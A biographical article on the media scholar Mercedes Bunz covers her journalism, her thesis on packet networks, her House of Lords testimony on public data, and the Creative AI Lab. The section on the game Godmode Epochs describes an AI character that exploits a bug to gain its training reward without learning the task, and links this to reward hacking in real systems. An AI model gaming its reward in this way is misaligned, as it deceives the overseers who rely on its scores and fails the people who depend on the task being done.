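# Mercedes Bunz: her career from digital journalism to a professorship in digital culture at King's College London

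## Berlin journalism, a doctorate on the internet's history and The Guardian, 1997 to 2011

Mercedes Bunz, born in Magdeburg in 1971, is a German media scholar and former journalist. Since 2022 she has been Professor of Digital Culture and Society in the Department of Digital Humanities at King's College London. Digital humanities studies culture with computational methods and digital technology with the methods of the humanities. Bunz trained in philosophy and art history, and she writes about how digital technology affects knowledge, work and public life.

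Readers need three technical terms to follow her later work. An algorithm is a fixed series of steps by which a computer turns an input into a result. Machine learning means building software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing every rule by hand. A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write. Language models came late in her career. She first wrote about the internet, then still new, for a music magazine in the late 1990s.

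### De:Bug

In 1997, three years before she took her master's degree at the Freie Universität Berlin, Bunz founded the Berlin monthly *De:Bug* with Sascha Kösch, Riley Reinhold and Benjamin Weiss. Its subtitle was "Monatszeitung für elektronische Lebensaspekte", roughly "monthly paper for the electronic aspects of life". The editors covered both electronic music and digital culture, assuming that readers who cared about one would care about the other. On her CV, Bunz says she developed the concept, co-led a team of seven editors and "managed chaos successfully and with some humour". She was editor-in-chief from 1999 until 2001.

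Ars Electronica, the festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria, interviewed Bunz in 2001, the year after the dot-com crash. The introduction to her interview, in *TAKEOVER Interviews*, credits *De:Bug*'s success to enthusiasm instead of "burning venture capital". Bunz told the festival that the mixture of music and digital culture was essential to the magazine, and that people could be professional and idealistic at the same time. On the festival's theme, she counted *De:Bug* as part of the phenomenon that the organisers wanted to examine, but she doubted that art drives the development of society.

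She was also already writing theory, and her essay "Das Mensch-Maschine-Verhältnis" ("The relationship between human and machine") appeared around this time in the collection *Sound Signatures*. In it she argues for widening media theory, the study of how recording and transmission technologies shape a culture, using the examples of Kraftwerk, the Detroit techno collective Underground Resistance and the rapper Missy Elliott. Her doctorate later widened media theory in a different direction, to include the network.

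### The thesis: from storage to distribution

According to her Leuphana University profile, Bunz wrote the thesis with Joseph Vogl at the Bauhaus University Weimar. She had a scholarship from the Heinrich Böll Foundation and finished in 2005. While working on it, she taught a seminar in Weimar on authorship and "the dangerous moment of the copy" (2003), joined a postgraduate programme on transnational media events in Giessen (2004), and went to the United States as a Fulbright scholar to study the role of the media in American society (2005). The thesis is a history of the internet from the 1950s to the 1980s, and the Berlin publisher Kadmos published it as a book in 2008.

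The title appears in two forms. On her CV Bunz gives it as *Vom Speichern zum Verteilen*, "from storing to distributing". The media theorist Christoph Engemann cites the book as *Vom Speicher zum Verteiler*, "from the store to the distributor", and Monoskop's *Mercedes Bunz*, an entry in an online reference work on the arts and media, has the same wording. This is probably the published title, since Engemann was citing the book by page number. Its meaning differs slightly from the CV's version because it names two devices rather than two activities. Bunz and Monoskop both give the English title as "From Storage to Distribution".

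Engemann (2011), in *Verteiltes Überleben*, an essay on the origins of distributed networks, names Bunz's book as a recent attempt to fill a gap in media theory. He starts from a definition by Friedrich Kittler, the best-known German media theorist of the period, who in 1985 described the subject of his research as the "network of techniques and institutions" by which a culture addresses, stores and processes the data that matter to it. Yet media theorists, Engemann observes, hardly ever went on to study the connections between computers. They were interested in the single machine that could turn sound, image and text alike into binary code.

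He takes from it Bunz's claim that the internet changes the relationship between two elementary functions of any medium, storing and transmitting. A station in the network, she argues, stores a piece of a message only to send it on, so storage becomes a step within distribution. During that brief stop, in her phrase, the transmission "informs itself about the current state of the medium". People usually think of storage instead as keeping things for later, as a library keeps books.

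To follow the point one has to know how such a network moves a message. Engemann tells that story through Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that the US Air Force had founded after the Second World War. In September 1962, a month before the Cuban missile crisis, Baran published a paper on how military command posts might go on communicating after a nuclear attack. He compared three layouts:

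- In a centralised network every station communicates through one hub, and an enemy who destroys the hub isolates everyone.
- In a decentralised network several smaller hubs hang from a central one. Parts of it can survive a strike, but the loss of a few hubs can still end communication.
- In a distributed network the stations connect to one another by many routes, and no single point is indispensable.

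Baran defined survival as the percentage of stations that come through an attack and stay electrically connected to the largest surviving group. In his models, the figure for distributed networks was above 50 per cent even after massive strikes. He also showed that engineers could build such a network from cheap, unreliable standard parts, without expensive bunkers.

The obstacle was the way telephone networks carried calls. Under circuit switching, the exchange sets up a closed electrical circuit between two parties and reserves it until they finish. This is fairly simple with a central hub but very hard to manage in a distributed network, where lines may fail at any moment. Nobody else can use a reserved line, either. Baran therefore gave up reserved lines and divided the messages. A computer turns the message, whether speech or text, into ones and zeros and cuts these into packets (Baran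 called them "blocks"). Each packet has a header with the sender's and receiver's addresses and some data for detecting errors. The packets then travel independently. At every station a computer briefly stores the packet, reads the header and passes it to a neighbouring station, a routine that engineers call store-and-forward. The receiving station puts the packets back in order and requests copies of any missing ones from the sender. If all this happens quickly enough, users believe they have an ordinary line.

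This momentary holding is what Bunz means by storage. Her description of it is sound, but Engemann finds it incomplete because she does not show how a medium can report on its own condition. He explains this with Baran's "handover number", a running count of the hops a packet has made. Each station keeps a table of these counts, sorted by where the packets came from and which line they arrived on. If packets from a distant station have been reaching a relay after three hops on one line and five on another, the relay uses the three-hop line to send packets to that station, or the next best line if that one fails. Every passing packet updates the tables used to route later packets, so nobody needs a map of the whole network.

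Engemann adds an important qualification in a footnote. Older systems such as the post also held messages in order to pass them on, so storing for the sake of sending is not new in itself. In those systems, though, the relay was separate from the people who sent and received, and they had no access to it. In Baran's design every station is sender, receiver and relay at once. That narrows what is original in the internet and makes the other half of Bunz's sentence more important, where she says that the transmission learns the state of the medium but doesn't explain how. Her thesis is a good observation about what packet networks do, but it needs a mechanism, which Baran's paper can supply.

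A history built on such an observation differs from the kind most common at the time, in which the pioneers of computer networking wrote about their own past. Hellige (2006) caricatured their version as men making history, moving from vision to deed to victory. His own research indicated that nobody had planned today's internet from the start and that critical users supplied many of the innovations that made it succeed. He therefore described a learning process among many people rather than the work of heroes. Bunz's argument, as Engemann reports it, is about how the job of storage changed, so it matters little who had the idea first. Nor does her point depend on the Cold War setting, which is Engemann's theme, because a packet waits at a station for the same reason whether the engineers feared missiles or only wanted to share expensive computers.

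The designer Melih Bilgil drew on the book for *History of the Internet*, a 2009 animated film.

### zitty, Tagesspiegel and The Guardian

After finishing her thesis, Bunz was a postdoctoral researcher at Bielefeld University in 2006, in a programme on how societies have organised, controlled and destroyed bodies of knowledge. In the same year she became editor-in-chief of *zitty*, a fortnightly Berlin city magazine, now closed, that she describes as the oldest and best known of its kind. She led 15 editors, about twice as many as at *De:Bug*, and developed new formats for the magazine. *zitty* also relaunched its website and database while she was editor. She wrote for the magazine about urban life, pop and social questions.

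In 2007 Bunz moved from *zitty* to *Der Tagesspiegel*, a Berlin daily also owned by the publisher Holtzbrinck, as editor-in-chief of its online edition. She led up to 20 editors. She had to invent forms of journalism suited to the web, bring the print editors into the online operation and keep them motivated. Her CV also lists "endless defending of online journalism". She advised on what she calls "spreadability", meaning how readily a piece circulates once published, and also taught a seminar on online journalism at the University of the Arts in Berlin. In 2008 a Buenos Aires publisher issued a collection of her essays on pop under the title *La utopía de la copia* ("The utopia of the copy"), a subject she had taken up in the Weimar seminar five years earlier.

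News of her departure from *Tagesspiegel* came in August 2009. Alan Rusbridger, then editor of *The Guardian*, had offered her a post as technology reporter, according to the German broadcaster DW, and she moved to London to take it. After managing other journalists at *De:Bug*, *zitty* and *Tagesspiegel*, she was a reporter again, writing in English about technology and media, mainly online journalism and social networks. She had spent two years arguing with newsroom colleagues about online journalism, and could now watch how other publishers dealt with it.

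In 2010 the Deutscher Fachjournalisten-Verband, the German association of specialist journalists, gave Bunz its annual Fachjournalisten-Preis at a congress in Berlin. A book of portraits of Germany's new leading voices in digital journalism, published the same year, included chapters on her, Markus Beckedahl, Wolfgang Blau and Katharina Borchert.

Accounts differ on when Bunz left *The Guardian*. Her CV dates the post from 2009 to 2010, while other biographical accounts say she stayed until the beginning of 2011. The CV gives only years, so the dates may differ by only a few weeks around the new year. Her attention had begun to shift before then. On 25 October 2010 she spoke in a session on civil society and the media at Elevate, a festival in Graz, Austria. The festival's speaker note, *Mercedes Bunz* (2010), mentions a book in progress with the working title "A world on algorithms. How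 digitalisation shook up the order of things". Her book on algorithms came out in German two years later, and its title became *The Silent Revolution* in English.

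## Algorithms, connected objects and public data: the move into university research, 2011 to 2018

Bunz began her return to academia in 2011 with a joint fellowship from the Centre for the Humanities at Utrecht University and Impakt, a media art festival in the same city. According to Leuphana University, she wrote her book on algorithms with the fellowship's support.

### The Silent Revolution

Suhrkamp published the German edition, *Die stille Revolution*, in October 2012. Palgrave Macmillan published the English edition, *The Silent Revolution*, on 31 October 2013 but gave it a copyright date of 2014, the year Bunz uses on her own list. The German subtitle is about how algorithms transform knowledge, work, the public sphere and politics. The English subtitle replaces algorithms with "digitalization" and the public sphere with journalism.

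In *Die stille Revolution*, Bunz compares the way algorithms are changing the work of the professional middle class to the way machines changed manual work during the industrial revolution of the nineteenth century. Teachers, doctors, journalists and engineers used to owe their standing to knowledge that other people could not easily get, but anyone can now find much of it with a search engine. Software can also do part of professional work. Bunz gives the example of document review, which American firms used to give to lawyers. "E-discovery" programs could scan 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000.

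In the first chapter of *The Silent Revolution*, Bunz (2014) takes her example from her own trade, journalism, and discusses Stats Monkey, an algorithm that writes sports reports. The example is well chosen because much of a match report restates facts already in a table of results. She traces the debate about such programs back to artificial intelligence and to what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in 1949 called the "ghost in the machine", the mistaken idea that a separate mind inside the body steers it. People who look for a mind in the writing program repeat the mistake. She argues that technology has no such mind and is a tool, though one that changes the conditions of knowledge.

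Bunz concluded from her case studies that algorithms would not replace experts, because somebody still has to put the information in context. In *The Silent Revolution* she also wants people to be more active in their dealings with technology.

The industrial comparison weakens this conclusion, because machines eliminated most hand weavers' work instead of just changing it. Her reassurance also depended on the software of the time, which could find a document or fill in a match report but could not explain why either mattered. Language models now supply much of that context. The case for keeping experts today has to rest on something else, such as a person's responsibility for the result.

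### Hybrid publishing and meson press

In 2012 Bunz became director of the Hybrid Publishing Lab at Leuphana University in Lüneburg, near Hamburg, where she also lectured in cultural and media studies. The lab explored academic publishing in the digital age. The development bank of Lower Saxony funded the project from May 2012 to March 2016. Bunz managed it with Martin Warnke and Timon Beyes, and Leuphana University lists 15 other staff. She remained interested in the subject of her doctorate, and in October 2013 she organised a two-day meeting at Leuphana on new German media theories, called "After Kittler".

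Much of the lab's work concerned open access, the practice of putting scholarly work online for anyone to read free of charge. Traditionally libraries and readers pay the publisher, so under open access somebody else has to cover the editing and production. This is harder for books, which cost more to make than articles. In January 2014 Bunz was one of 12 contributors to an article on who should pay for open access monographs, the book-length studies on which humanities careers largely depend. Three months later she published "The Returned", her own article on the future of the monograph.

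She also tried the model in practice as a co-founder of meson press, an open access publisher in Lüneburg. In 2017 meson published *Symptoms of the Planetary Condition*, a "critical vocabulary" that she edited with Birgit Mara Kaiser and Kathrin Thiele. Bunz wrote the entries on work, technology and capital.

### Westminster and The Internet of Things

From 2014 to 2018 Bunz was senior lecturer in digital media and journalism at the University of Westminster in London. She taught multimedia journalism and social media, and her research moved from software on screens to software in objects. "Things Are Not to Blame", an essay from 2015, deals with this subject. She then wrote *The Internet of Things* with her Westminster colleague Graham Meikle. Bunz dates the book to 2017, but the university's repository lists it under 2018. She joined a working group on the internet of things at the British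 Standards Institution.

Bunz and Meikle define the internet of things as the uses and processes that follow when someone gives a thing a network address and fits it with sensors. They claim that such things become media. A wristband with a motion sensor, for example, records how its wearer moves. A network address lets it send the record elsewhere, and software turns the record into a statement, such as a number of steps, or into an instruction to another device. This makes the wristband a medium by Kittler's definition, under which media address, store and process data. In the terms of Bunz's thesis, household objects had become stations in the network.

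The research behind the book consisted of 30 case studies and interviews with people who develop the technology. Bunz and Laima Janciute, a research fellow at Westminster, summarised it in a policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2018). The cases include the Fitbit activity tracker, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, self-driving cars, Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the self-service checkout. Bunz and Meikle found that objects had gained three kinds of skill, each of which brought a difficulty. An assistant that understands speech has to keep its microphone on, which raises privacy concerns. Cars and hospital software can recognise images, but these systems are easy to fool, and developers had not tested their reliability enough. Sensors that track habits make daily life more convenient but also make surveillance easier.

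The brief's boldest conclusion is that things which make automatic decisions reach "a new kind of self-sufficiency" and so gain agency. This is consistent with *The Silent Revolution*, where technology was a tool, only if agency means a wider range of action and not a will. A self-parking car sets the angle of its wheels, but its makers and driver decide that it should park. Thirty hand-picked cases can establish what connected objects are able to do, but they are weak evidence for the further claim that the internet of things was "already a mass phenomenon".

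### Evidence to the House of Lords

The study of connected objects also led Bunz to data. In 2017 a House of Lords committee under Lord Clement-Jones was examining the economic, ethical and social effects of AI, and she sent it written evidence. Her reasoning is short. AI programs create knowledge by processing data, and they take over knowledge tasks and even decisions. To train them, developers need a great deal of good data. Whether that data exists depends heavily on government. Bunz (2017), in *Submission to House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, therefore made four proposals:

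- The UK should have a strategy for creating large, high-quality datasets.
- It should identify the sectors in which such datasets are most desirable.
- It should give businesses incentives to open and share their data.
- It should foster "data sovereignty", so that the country depends less on algorithms in US products.

She illustrated the cost with ImageNet, a database of labelled pictures that researchers use to train image recognition. At its peak, ImageNet employed 48,940 people in 167 countries to sort about 14 million images. The House of Lords committee repeated these figures in its report, *AI in the UK*, to help explain why universities, charities and small firms struggle to compete.

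On 31 October 2017 Bunz testified in person. Beside her sat Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, who heads the UK's data protection regulator, and Sandra Wachter, a lawyer and researcher in data ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute. The chairman began by asking who should own data. UK Parliament published the transcript, from which one can set out Bunz's argument in steps:

1. AI now creates new information and does not just manage what people already have. Large datasets have therefore acquired a new value.
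2. One person's data is usually worth little. The value lies in collective data, meaning data about many people or events held together.
3. The state holds collective data of this kind. It has fewer "users" than Google or Facebook, but its data on health and transport is very good.
4. The state should therefore take responsibility for this data and use it to create something in the public interest.

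The second step is sound for machine learning, because a program learns to recognise a disease by comparing many scans of sick and healthy eyes, and learns almost nothing from a single scan. Bunz added a practical objection to paying individuals for their health data. Somebody has to know whose record it is to pay the patient, which makes it difficult to keep the record anonymous.

Other witnesses to the inquiry gave reasons to doubt the third step. Many NHS records were still on paper, and the radiologist Hugh Harvey called medical data "very chaotic at source". The Confederation of British Industry, which represents employers, disputed that raw data is valuable at all, saying that the value comes from expertise in processing it. Her proposal is still possible despite both objections, since somebody could pay to digitise and prepare the records, but it would cost more than "the state already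 has the data" suggests.

The fourth step caused the most discussion, because Bunz had spoken of the state "owning" the data. When the chairman asked whether she meant state ownership in place of individual ownership, she confirmed that she did. Denham replied that data protection law deals with rights and responsibilities more than with property. When a patient gives information to a doctor, the doctor arguably owns the resulting record, but the patient keeps rights over its use. Wachter agreed, saying that the law protects people and does not include the idea of owning data.

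Viscount Ridley, a Conservative peer, said that his medical information starts with him, passes to the NHS and goes on to Google, and that each of them adds value. He asked why ownership should stop at the NHS, and not with the patient or the company. Bunz answered that she did not want it to stop there, and that the NHS should prepare the data so that others could use it further, for research and perhaps for business. "It is not ownership", she said, adding that the state has a responsibility to create processes that give access. Ridley asked whether all three witnesses disliked the analogy with property, and Denham offered "custody and control" instead.

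Bunz had stopped using the word, which improved her argument. If many people are to work with a dataset, the important question is who may grant access and on what terms. Property is a poor model for something that several people can use at once without taking it from one another. Her remark to Westminster's press office that data is "the new oil", in CAMRI's *Dr Mercedes Bunz presents AI research* (2017), was a poor comparison for the same reason, since oil can be burned only once.

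Later in the session, she told the peers that different data needs different access rules. Data from her Oyster card, the London travel pass, might go to the highest bidder, she said, but health data should go to the most interesting research. She wanted one central steward, because a recent government-commissioned review of the AI industry had divided responsibility among several institutions with nobody to coordinate them. To protect privacy, she recommended research into differential privacy. Wachter explained that this method lets researchers query a database without being given the data.

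Bunz also warned that a few companies might monopolise the data for AI. She said Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM had nearly decided the competition in language processing, whereas health and transport were still open. Her warning about concentration has held up better than her list of winners, because the competition was less settled than she thought. OpenAI, which she did not name, released ChatGPT five years later.

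When Baroness Grender asked about prejudice in AI systems, Bunz said that a government that helped make datasets could check them for bias. Grender called this "quite a passive approach" and doubted that government could be trusted to do it, given its slow progress on equal pay. Bunz then added technical tests, research money and regulation to her answer, and said that the authorities often fail to enforce existing laws. At the end, the peers asked each witness for one recommendation. Bunz again recommended creating datasets, which she called urgent.

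### The Moorfields figure

Bunz gave Ridley an example of the access she had in mind. She said DeepMind, the London AI company Google had bought, "got 1.6 million patients' data from the Moorfields Eye Hospital" to train software on eye diseases, and added, "We want more of that".

The number is wrong for Moorfields. DeepMind (2016) announced that the hospital would share one million anonymised eye scans and some related anonymous information, and the optometrists' association's news item *Moorfields enters into partnership with Google DeepMind* (AOP, 2016) gives the same figure. The figure is also for scans, not patients, and one patient may have several.

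The 1.6 million figure belongs to a different agreement, between DeepMind and the Royal Free, a London NHS trust. Wired-Gov's *Royal Free* (2017) reports that the trust gave DeepMind personal data on around 1.6 million patients to test a system for detecting acute kidney injury. Denham's office ruled in July 2017, four months before the hearing, that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because it had not adequately told patients about the test. Later in the session, Lord Hollick asked about the Royal Free. Denham mentioned the 1.6 million records and said the trust had neither consulted her office nor anonymised them, but nobody at the table connected this with what Bunz had said.

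The error most likely came from confusing two DeepMind projects, and her argument does not depend on the size of the dataset. But the projects differ in the respect that Denham and Wachter cared about, because Moorfields removed patients' identities before sharing its data, while the Royal Free passed on identifiable records. If a theory places the value of data in the collection, it is easy to overlook the people whose records are in it, and the Royal Free case is an example of why that matters. The Royal Free project was not even an AI project, since the resulting app, Streams, used no machine learning.

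### What the committee used

The committee published its report on 16 April 2018. The University of Westminster announced in CAMRI's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* that the peers had cited "extensive work" by Bunz. The committee drew on her evidence in six numbered paragraphs, though in two of these only in a footnote.

Her clearest contribution concerns data portability, the right to take one's personal data from one company to another. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation was about to introduce this right, and Wachter expected it to help new firms compete. Bunz welcomed it but warned that individuals moving their own records would not produce a dataset large enough to create knowledge or businesses. In the House of Lords report, the peers quote her call for "a strategy to actively create big data" in healthcare, transport, science and education. They also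 cite her among the witnesses who pointed to the government's own datasets, and among those who thought open, representative public data could reduce bias. They credit only her with proposing that government write guidance on creating datasets.

The committee changed its mind about data ownership, as Bunz had. The peers explained that they had begun by thinking about who owns data but had come to prefer the word "control", and they credited all three witnesses of 31 October. This was generous to Bunz, who had at first argued for state ownership. In the healthcare chapter, they attributed to her and Denham the point that data gains value each time someone processes it, though this is closer to Ridley's question than to either woman's answer.

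The committee recommended that public bodies make their data available to AI researchers and developers "wherever possible and appropriate" and digitise their records in compatible formats. This resembles her first proposal, but many witnesses had asked for open public data, so her influence is hard to measure. None of the six paragraphs addresses her fourth proposal, on dependence on US products, though the committee worried that small British firms could not compete with large, mostly American ones.

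The peers also told public bodies to learn what their data is worth before they negotiate, a condition missing from Bunz's testimony. The committee was responding to a warning from the entrepreneur Mike Lynch that the NHS might give its data away to AI companies and then have to buy back the resulting products at whatever price the companies set.

Bunz addressed this danger later in 2018 in the policy brief with Janciute, which criticised the government for seeing AI mainly from a business perspective. Bunz and Janciute still wanted large public databases, but their first recommendation was now that public services should use AI in a way that builds up knowledge inside public institutions instead of privatising it. They also asked for a permanent body to audit AI systems, clear liability when an algorithm causes harm, and a public information campaign with the BBC's help. In health, welfare,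 criminal justice and education, they would allow only AI that can explain its decisions. Bunz had been optimistic about this at the hearing, predicting that within a few years people would no longer accept AI as a black box so easily.

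## King's College London: posts, the Creative AI Lab and views on AI policy

Bunz moved from Westminster to King's College London in 2018 at the same rank, as Senior Lecturer in Digital Society in the Department of Digital Humanities. She became Reader in Digital Culture and Society in 2021 and Professor in 2022. From 2019 to 2022 she was also deputy head of the department, an administrative job that an academic does for a few years alongside the ordinary post. In Britain, professor is the highest academic rank, and most university teachers do not hold it. A senior lecturer is one step above a lecturer and roughly equivalent to an American associate professor. A reader ranks between senior lecturer and professor. Universities give the title for research, though many have dropped it.

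Some online profiles are out of date, such as Poesiefestival's *Mercedes Bunz, Germany* (2020), which still lists her as deputy head. Her current university profile, King's College London's *Professor Mercedes Bunz*, lists her as professor, co-founder of the Creative AI Lab and a member of Terra Critica, an interdisciplinary network for the critical humanities.

She also held a 2025-26 fellowship at the university's Digital Futures Institute for a project on automation in shipping. *Digital Futures Institute announces eleven new Fellows for 2025-26* (2025) lists Alex Gould, who teaches defence studies, as principal investigator and Bunz as co-investigator. According to King's College London's *Institute Fellows 2025-26*, they want to explain why some digital futures come about and others do not, and where people other than regulators could intervene.

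### Communication

Bunz's first book at King's was *Communication* (2019), which she wrote with Finn Brunton, a historian of digital culture, and Paula Bialski, a sociologist. The University of Minnesota Press published it with meson press. Bunz herself lists it as *(Machine) Communication*, which describes the subject better, since the book covers communicating with machines as well as through them. Brunton's part covers network timekeeping, automated trolling and early attempts to contact extraterrestrial life. Bialski studied how software developers communicate when several write the same code. Bunz examined interfaces and found that technology often addresses adult users as if they were very young children.

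Such an interface is easy to use but gives people little reason to ask what the machine is doing. The Creative AI Lab, which Bunz started the same year, deals with the part the interface hides.

### The Creative AI Lab

Bunz founded the Lab with Eva Jäger, a curator at Serpentine, a public art gallery in London's Kensington Gardens. The Art Newspaper (2024) reports that Serpentine has worked on AI since 2014. Artists who made work for the gallery built datasets and altered interfaces, but visitors saw only the finished piece. In *Creative AI Lab*, Jäger calls this hidden part the "back end" of art-making. She says the Lab has no mandate to commission or exhibit art, which frees it to study how artists work. Jäger brought inside knowledge of the commissions, and Bunz, as principal investigator, brought the university's research. Jäger recalls a talk in which Bunz warned that the arts and humanities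 would become irrelevant if they criticised technology without learning its details.

King's College London's *The Creative AI Lab* (2023) lists four funders: the university, Serpentine, a Google grant programme for artists and machine learning, and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), which distributes public research money. The Google funding is a little awkward, since Bunz had warned the House of Lords about the company's hold on data. A separate scholarship paid for a doctoral student, Alasdair Milne.

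The Lab opened its website on 9 July 2020 with a database, which King's College London's *The Department of Digital Humanities and the Serpentine launch Creative AI Lab* (2020) describes as a collection for artists, engineers, curators and researchers. The curator Luba Elliott had spent about a year working with Jäger and Bunz to fill it (Elliott, 2020, *Luba Elliott on the Emergence of the Creative AI Field*). The database contains tools, which are software for generating images or text or for helping with research and simulation, and resources, which are texts for thinking critically about AI.

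Before the Creative AI Lab's database existed, artists had to choose between huge general code repositories such as GitHub and tips from other artists. The Lab's *What new tools are available to artists?* explains that it changed the entries in 2023, when companies were releasing many new products built on large models. In new entries, the Lab assesses a tool's transparency, how far artists can adapt it, how well it works with other software, the quality of the research behind it and its tendency to redistribute. The Lab does not exclude tools it assesses poorly, but lets users decide whether to reject them.

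The Lab is still active. In September 2026 it held a launch for *Vector Media*, a book on image generation.

### Godmode Epochs

One project that Jäger and Bunz helped to research is *Godmode Epochs*, a computer game by the artist duo dmstfctn. It grew out of a performance at the gallery on 3 December 2022. Serpentine's *dmstfctn* (2022) describes the setting as a replica of the simulated supermarkets in which companies train software for shops without cashiers.

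Such software has to recognise thousands of products from any angle. Photographing and labelling them all would take too long, so developers use a game engine, the software that draws the world of a video game, to generate pictures known as synthetic data. They also vary the objects and surroundings at random, so that a real shop will look to the model like one more variation.

In the game, players accompany a sad-looking AI character called the Agent along endless shelves and click on suitable products to add them to its dataset. Wrong pairings frustrate the Agent. Partway through, it finds a bug that lets it finish the training without identifying the groceries. It exploits the bug because cheating brings a high reward for little effort, and afterwards it cannot do the job it was training for.

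The same thing happens in real machine learning. Developers cannot reward "recognising groceries" directly. They reward a score meant to measure it, and a system that finds another way to raise the score gets no extra reward for learning the task. In *Turret Theory*, Milne connects the plot with misalignment, which is when an AI system fails to act as people intend. He cites the researchers Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, who see cheating by AI agents as a considerable danger as agents become more powerful.

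However, the Agent is a scripted character, and its bug is part of the plot. Players learn how a known fault arises, but their play is not evidence of how common or serious that fault is. Milne also says that the game shows the system around the neural network (the agent, its surroundings and the data) but not the workings of the network itself. The network consists of layers of adjustable numbers used for recognition.

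Some other artists the Lab supports work more directly with the model. Allison Parrish lets visitors move sliders to change how a language system behaves. Adam Harvey works on the data instead, tracing the origin of the photographs that developers use to train facial recognition. The Lab considers such art a contribution to explainable AI. That is generous, because engineers usually use the term to mean an account of why a model gave a particular result, which a game cannot provide. The Lab's other claim, that the art teaches the public how AI systems work, is easier to accept.

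### Two essays on power

Bunz published two essays in 2022 on how critics should think about AI. She wrote the first with Claudia Aradau, a professor of international politics at King's, for the journal *Radical Philosophy*. *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?* discusses left-wing critiques of AI and begins with a letter from November 2021 in which more than 140 AI researchers asked the German government to oppose autonomous weapons. The researchers wrote that most AI researchers do not want to build AI weapons, just as most chemists do not want to build chemical weapons.

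Aradau and Bunz doubt that anyone can separate good AI from bad in this way. The lines between productive and destructive uses, and between science and the military, have long been blurred. Software that finds a cereal packet on a shelf is not very different from software that finds a vehicle in drone footage. They also criticise what they call a "public epistemology of fear", a way of knowing about AI that singles out one frightening type or use. People who worry only about killer robots may overlook the program that checks benefit claims.

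The chemists' example is more useful than this argument allows, because it shows that a legal distinction can work even where the technical one is blurred. Chlorine purifies drinking water and has killed soldiers, so the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits toxic chemicals according to the purpose for which someone makes or holds them.

Without such a line, it is hard to avoid rejecting AI altogether. McQuillan (2022) comes close to that in *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* when he calls AI "a technology for managing social murder". Bunz clearly disagrees, since she runs a database that helps artists use it. She also does not fit the complaint in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with the subject. But anyone who takes her middle position has to say which uses are acceptable and who decides.

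The second essay, "How Not to Be Governed Like That by Our Digital Technologies", appeared in a collection on the future of critique. Its title adapts a phrase of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who described critique in a 1978 lecture as the art of not being governed in a particular way. People who practise it object to how they are governed, by whom and for what reasons, but not to all government.

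Bunz (2022), in *How not to be governed like this by our digital technologies*, asks what being governed by digital technologies means now that computers affect so much of life. People may be governed with digital technology, as an instrument of someone else's power, or by it, as a power in its own right that works differently from older ones. She suggests that politics counts while algorithms calculate, drawing on the philosopher Jacques Rancière, for whom politics is about who counts as a member of the community and so has a say. An algorithm that gives a benefit claimant a risk score instead calculates a value from data about many people, and the claimant may never learn that there was anything to dispute.

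The second possibility, that technology governs, is the weak point. Insurers and welfare offices calculated people's risks and needs long before computers, and somebody always chose the formula. Saying that technology governs may excuse the minister who ordered the system. Bunz's own best-known example of a harmful algorithm also supports this objection.

### After the Bletchley summit

King's College London collected its academics' reactions to the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). Bunz said that AI was exciting but needed monitoring because it was new. The risk of it going wrong was "very real", she said, because all AI systems, however impressive, show "sudden collapses that are often difficult to explain". She worried less about distant dangers than about systems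 already used in policing, welfare benefits, social housing and migration, often without much transparency or risk assessment. Her main proposal was that the government should list every AI system in public use on a website open to all citizens.

Her example was the algorithm used by Ofqual, the exam regulator for England. In 2020 ministers cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic, and teachers instead sent Ofqual a grade for each pupil and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. For most classes the algorithm used the teachers' ranking but not their grades. It took the school's results from earlier years, adjusted them for the current pupils' previous attainment, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. A brilliant pupil at a school with poor past results therefore had little chance of a top grade. In very small classes, which are more common at private schools, the teachers'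 grades stood, and these were usually higher. Nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades came out below the teachers' assessment. After several days of protest the government withdrew the results and used the teachers' grades.

Bunz said that the algorithm had "further downgraded disadvantaged students", and its method could have had that effect. But Ofqual had consulted the public on its approach months earlier, so a public list would not have revealed anything. Pupils needed an independent test of the grades before results were released. The algorithm also did not govern by itself, since ministers wanted grades in line with previous years and it was the means of producing them.

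A voluntary register of roughly the kind she wanted already existed. In 2021 the government had introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies explain what a tool does, why they use it and what data it needs. In February 2024, three months after her statement, the government announced that central departments would have to use it, and their records are on the government's website. Councils and police forces do not have to take part, which leaves gaps in social housing and policing, two of the areas Bunz had named.

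Her second complaint was that the summit declaration reminded companies of their responsibility for safety but gave them no framework to follow. She called it "astonishing" that the UK was leaving the government's work to businesses. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had said that it is hard to regulate something one does not fully understand. Bunz pointed out that the state was meanwhile testing this technology on citizens, and that the police minister had just endorsed facial recognition. This is her strongest argument, because using a system on the public requires at least as much understanding as regulating it.

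She was less fair about the summit itself. She did not mention the announcement of a British AI Safety Institute, which her colleague Raquel Iniesta, who works on statistical learning in medicine, welcomed. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests leading models, so the state has not left everything to companies. But it cannot require a company to change or withhold a model.

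The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill to impose them by the end of 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on making fully automated decisions about people but gave people the right to contest those decisions.

Bunz had also predicted that, without a British approach, other countries' frameworks would apply in the UK. This has partly happened with the European Union, whose AI Act covers British companies that sell there, but not with the United States, where President Trump revoked the executive order on AI safety in January 2025.

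### The choirs and the case for public AI

In May 2024 Bunz won a fellowship from BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), a £15.9 million AHRC programme led by the University of Edinburgh. King's College London's *Dr Mercedes Bunz awarded AHRC's BRAID Fellowship* (2024) names Serpentine as her partner. She asked how a cultural institution's experiments with AI could inform public policy, and she planned a report, workshops and a conference. She took on the project because she thought policymakers were getting their advice on AI from a narrow group of experts in private companies.

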